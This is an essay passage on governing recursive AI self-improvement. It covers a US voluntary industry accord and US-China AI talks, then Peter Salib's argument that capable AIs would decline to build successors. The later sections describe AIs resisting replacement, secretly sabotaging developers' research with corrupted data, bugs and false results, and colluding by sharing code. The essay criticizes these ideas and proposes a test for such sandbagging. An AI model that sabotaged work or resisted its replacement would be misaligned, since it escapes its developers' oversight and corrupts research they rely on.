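A government could solve the companies' problem by binding all of them at once, but the Trump administration chose a voluntary agreement whose measures do not limit self-improvement. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

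The accord also doesn't penalize cheating, so it wouldn't make players in a Prisoner's Dilemma hold back. It could help a little in the flammable house scenario if the auditors published enough for each company to see that the others were being careful. But the companies would first have to agree on what not to do.

Even if a law bound every American developer, the United States would still face the same choice, with China as the other player. At their meeting in Washington in September, Trump and Xi Jinping did agree to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, according to the White House, they also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Their "superintelligence" dialogue is therefore about AI in general.

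US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides in the dialogue to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

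Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported more vaguely that Xi had called on both countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes both. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement, but neither Bessent nor Xinhua mentions one in the statements Rediff quotes.

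An understanding about weapons doesn't cover a company that uses AI to design its next model. Like the heads of government's joint call, Xi's phrase about human control could cover such a company, but it commits nobody to anything specific. So by December the two countries had a way to report accidents and a plan to compare tests, but had announced no limit on RSI.

These steps could still help indirectly. If American and Chinese scientists compared their test results, they might come to similar views of the danger. In Conitzer's game, two governments that both believed *r* was very large would have little reason to race. A warning channel might also prevent one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. But a government could not learn from either step whether the other had secretly started RSI.

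Trust between the two governments remains limited. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to the Chinese state-media report *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026). The restriction may extend the American lead, which could make it safer for American companies to slow down. But it also shows China that the United States intends to stay ahead, which makes China harder to persuade to stop.

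George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen for the summit, told The Straits Times that progress was much easier on trade in farm products than on AI or chips (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). He thought both sides might start with something easy, to build trust. Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. If Chen is right, an agreement on self-improving AI would come late in this process, if at all.

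### Whether AI systems would refuse to improve themselves

Companies and governments may not be the only ones with a reason to hold back. The law professor Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI capable of improving itself would probably decline to. His argument goes like this:

1. A more capable AI with different goals would be dangerous to a less capable one, for the same reasons that it would be dangerous to people. It would compete for resources and might get rid of anyone able to interfere.
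2. An AI can't easily make sure that its successor has the same goals as itself.
3. An AI able to improve itself would understand both of these facts.
4. It would therefore wait until it had learned to align its successors.
5. If there were several such AIs, they could agree to wait together.

When Salib writes that AI systems fear or want something, this is shorthand for his claim that capable systems with goals would act as if they did.

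The second step may seem odd, since a program can copy its own code. Salib imagines an AI that makes paper clips and gives a more powerful successor the same instruction. If the instruction rewards each AI only for the clips it makes itself, the first AI has created a stronger competitor. The first AI could give both systems a shared score, but a system often learns to value something other than its score. The first AI might value bending metal because bending earned it rewards in training. Its successor might discover that casting is faster and come to value that instead. The successor would make more paper clips, but that outcome would be disastrous by the first AI's values.

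Something like this has happened in an experiment. Researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world where each chest needed a key and there were more chests than keys. The AI learned to value keys as well as chests. When the researchers moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, even though it needed only half of them.

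An AI could make exact copies of itself instead of retraining, but a copy with the goal "maximise the metal that I bend" would still be a rival, because it would want to bend the metal itself. The AI could also leave its software alone and run on faster chips. Salib considers this safer for the AI, though a large increase in speed alone might change its priorities. If the AI had to build a chip factory first, people would probably notice.

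Whether an AI holds back depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: to improve itself, to see the danger in doing so, and to align its successors. Salib expects AIs to see the danger first, because most people can follow the argument that self-improvement is dangerous, while few can advance AI research. He expects them to learn alignment last, since there are many more ways to build a capable AI than one that is both capable and aligned. If so, progress would level off at roughly human ability for a while, "at least if AIs have their way". People would then have a chance to solve alignment before the AIs did.

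The argument fails for an AI that can align its successors to itself. Such an AI would have nothing to fear from them, and if its goals were bad for people, it would pass those goals on to something much more powerful. Salib replies that AI is likely to gain this ability early only if alignment is fairly easy, in which case people would soon solve it too.

That reply assumes that aligning a successor is about as hard for an AI as for a person. *On the adolescence of technology*, a LessWrong forum discussion, speculates that an AI would have a large advantage in finding partial solutions because it is itself software. For example, it could run many experiments on copies of itself, which no person can do. Another comment predicts, much as Salib does, that an AI would put off full RSI until it had solved alignment, but that it would still quickly surpass people in every important ability that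 didn't carry this risk. Such a pause wouldn't give people much time.

An AI might also go ahead with an imperfect solution, as people do. Salib points out that developers tend to stop running old models once they have better ones, and he sees this as a further reason for AIs to resist progress. But the practice could instead encourage AIs to help with progress. If a model will be obsolete in six months whatever it does, it might do better to help build its replacement and try to pass on some of its goals.

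A bigger difficulty is that current AI systems work on their successors because people tell them to. Anthropic has described how much of its research Claude leads, and nothing in that account suggests that reluctance held Claude back. Salib's argument is about systems that pursue their own goals, so this doesn't refute it. He excludes tools that people use to improve AI but that have no picture of their own goals, and calls them "a serious danger". He also warns that people could lose the chance he describes by running millions of human-level AIs and letting them coordinate freely. Anthropic's 30,000 agents are an early step in that direction.

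An AI that wanted to refuse would have to overcome its developer, which could retrain it or give the work to another model. Salib suggests that a few AIs might secretly sabotage human research by corrupting data, adding bugs to code and producing false results. He thinks AIs might coordinate better than people because they could show each other their code and there would be few of them at first. The agents that attacked Hugging Face together show that AI systems can cooperate without being told to, although they weren't trying to hold back AI development.

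Salib presents such sabotage as a way AI might save people from destroying themselves. This would be a strange thing to hope for, because an AI that secretly damages its developer's research has already escaped human control. It would also have as much reason to sabotage a safer model as a more dangerous one, since any successor with different goals would threaten its own. If its goals were bad, a properly aligned successor would threaten them most.

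Developers could test for this behaviour now. They could give a model several hundred programming tasks twice each, described once as work on its own replacement and once as work on an unrelated product, and compare the results. If the model did consistently worse when told the work was for its replacement, that would be some evidence for Salib's view and a good reason not to let it work on the next training run.
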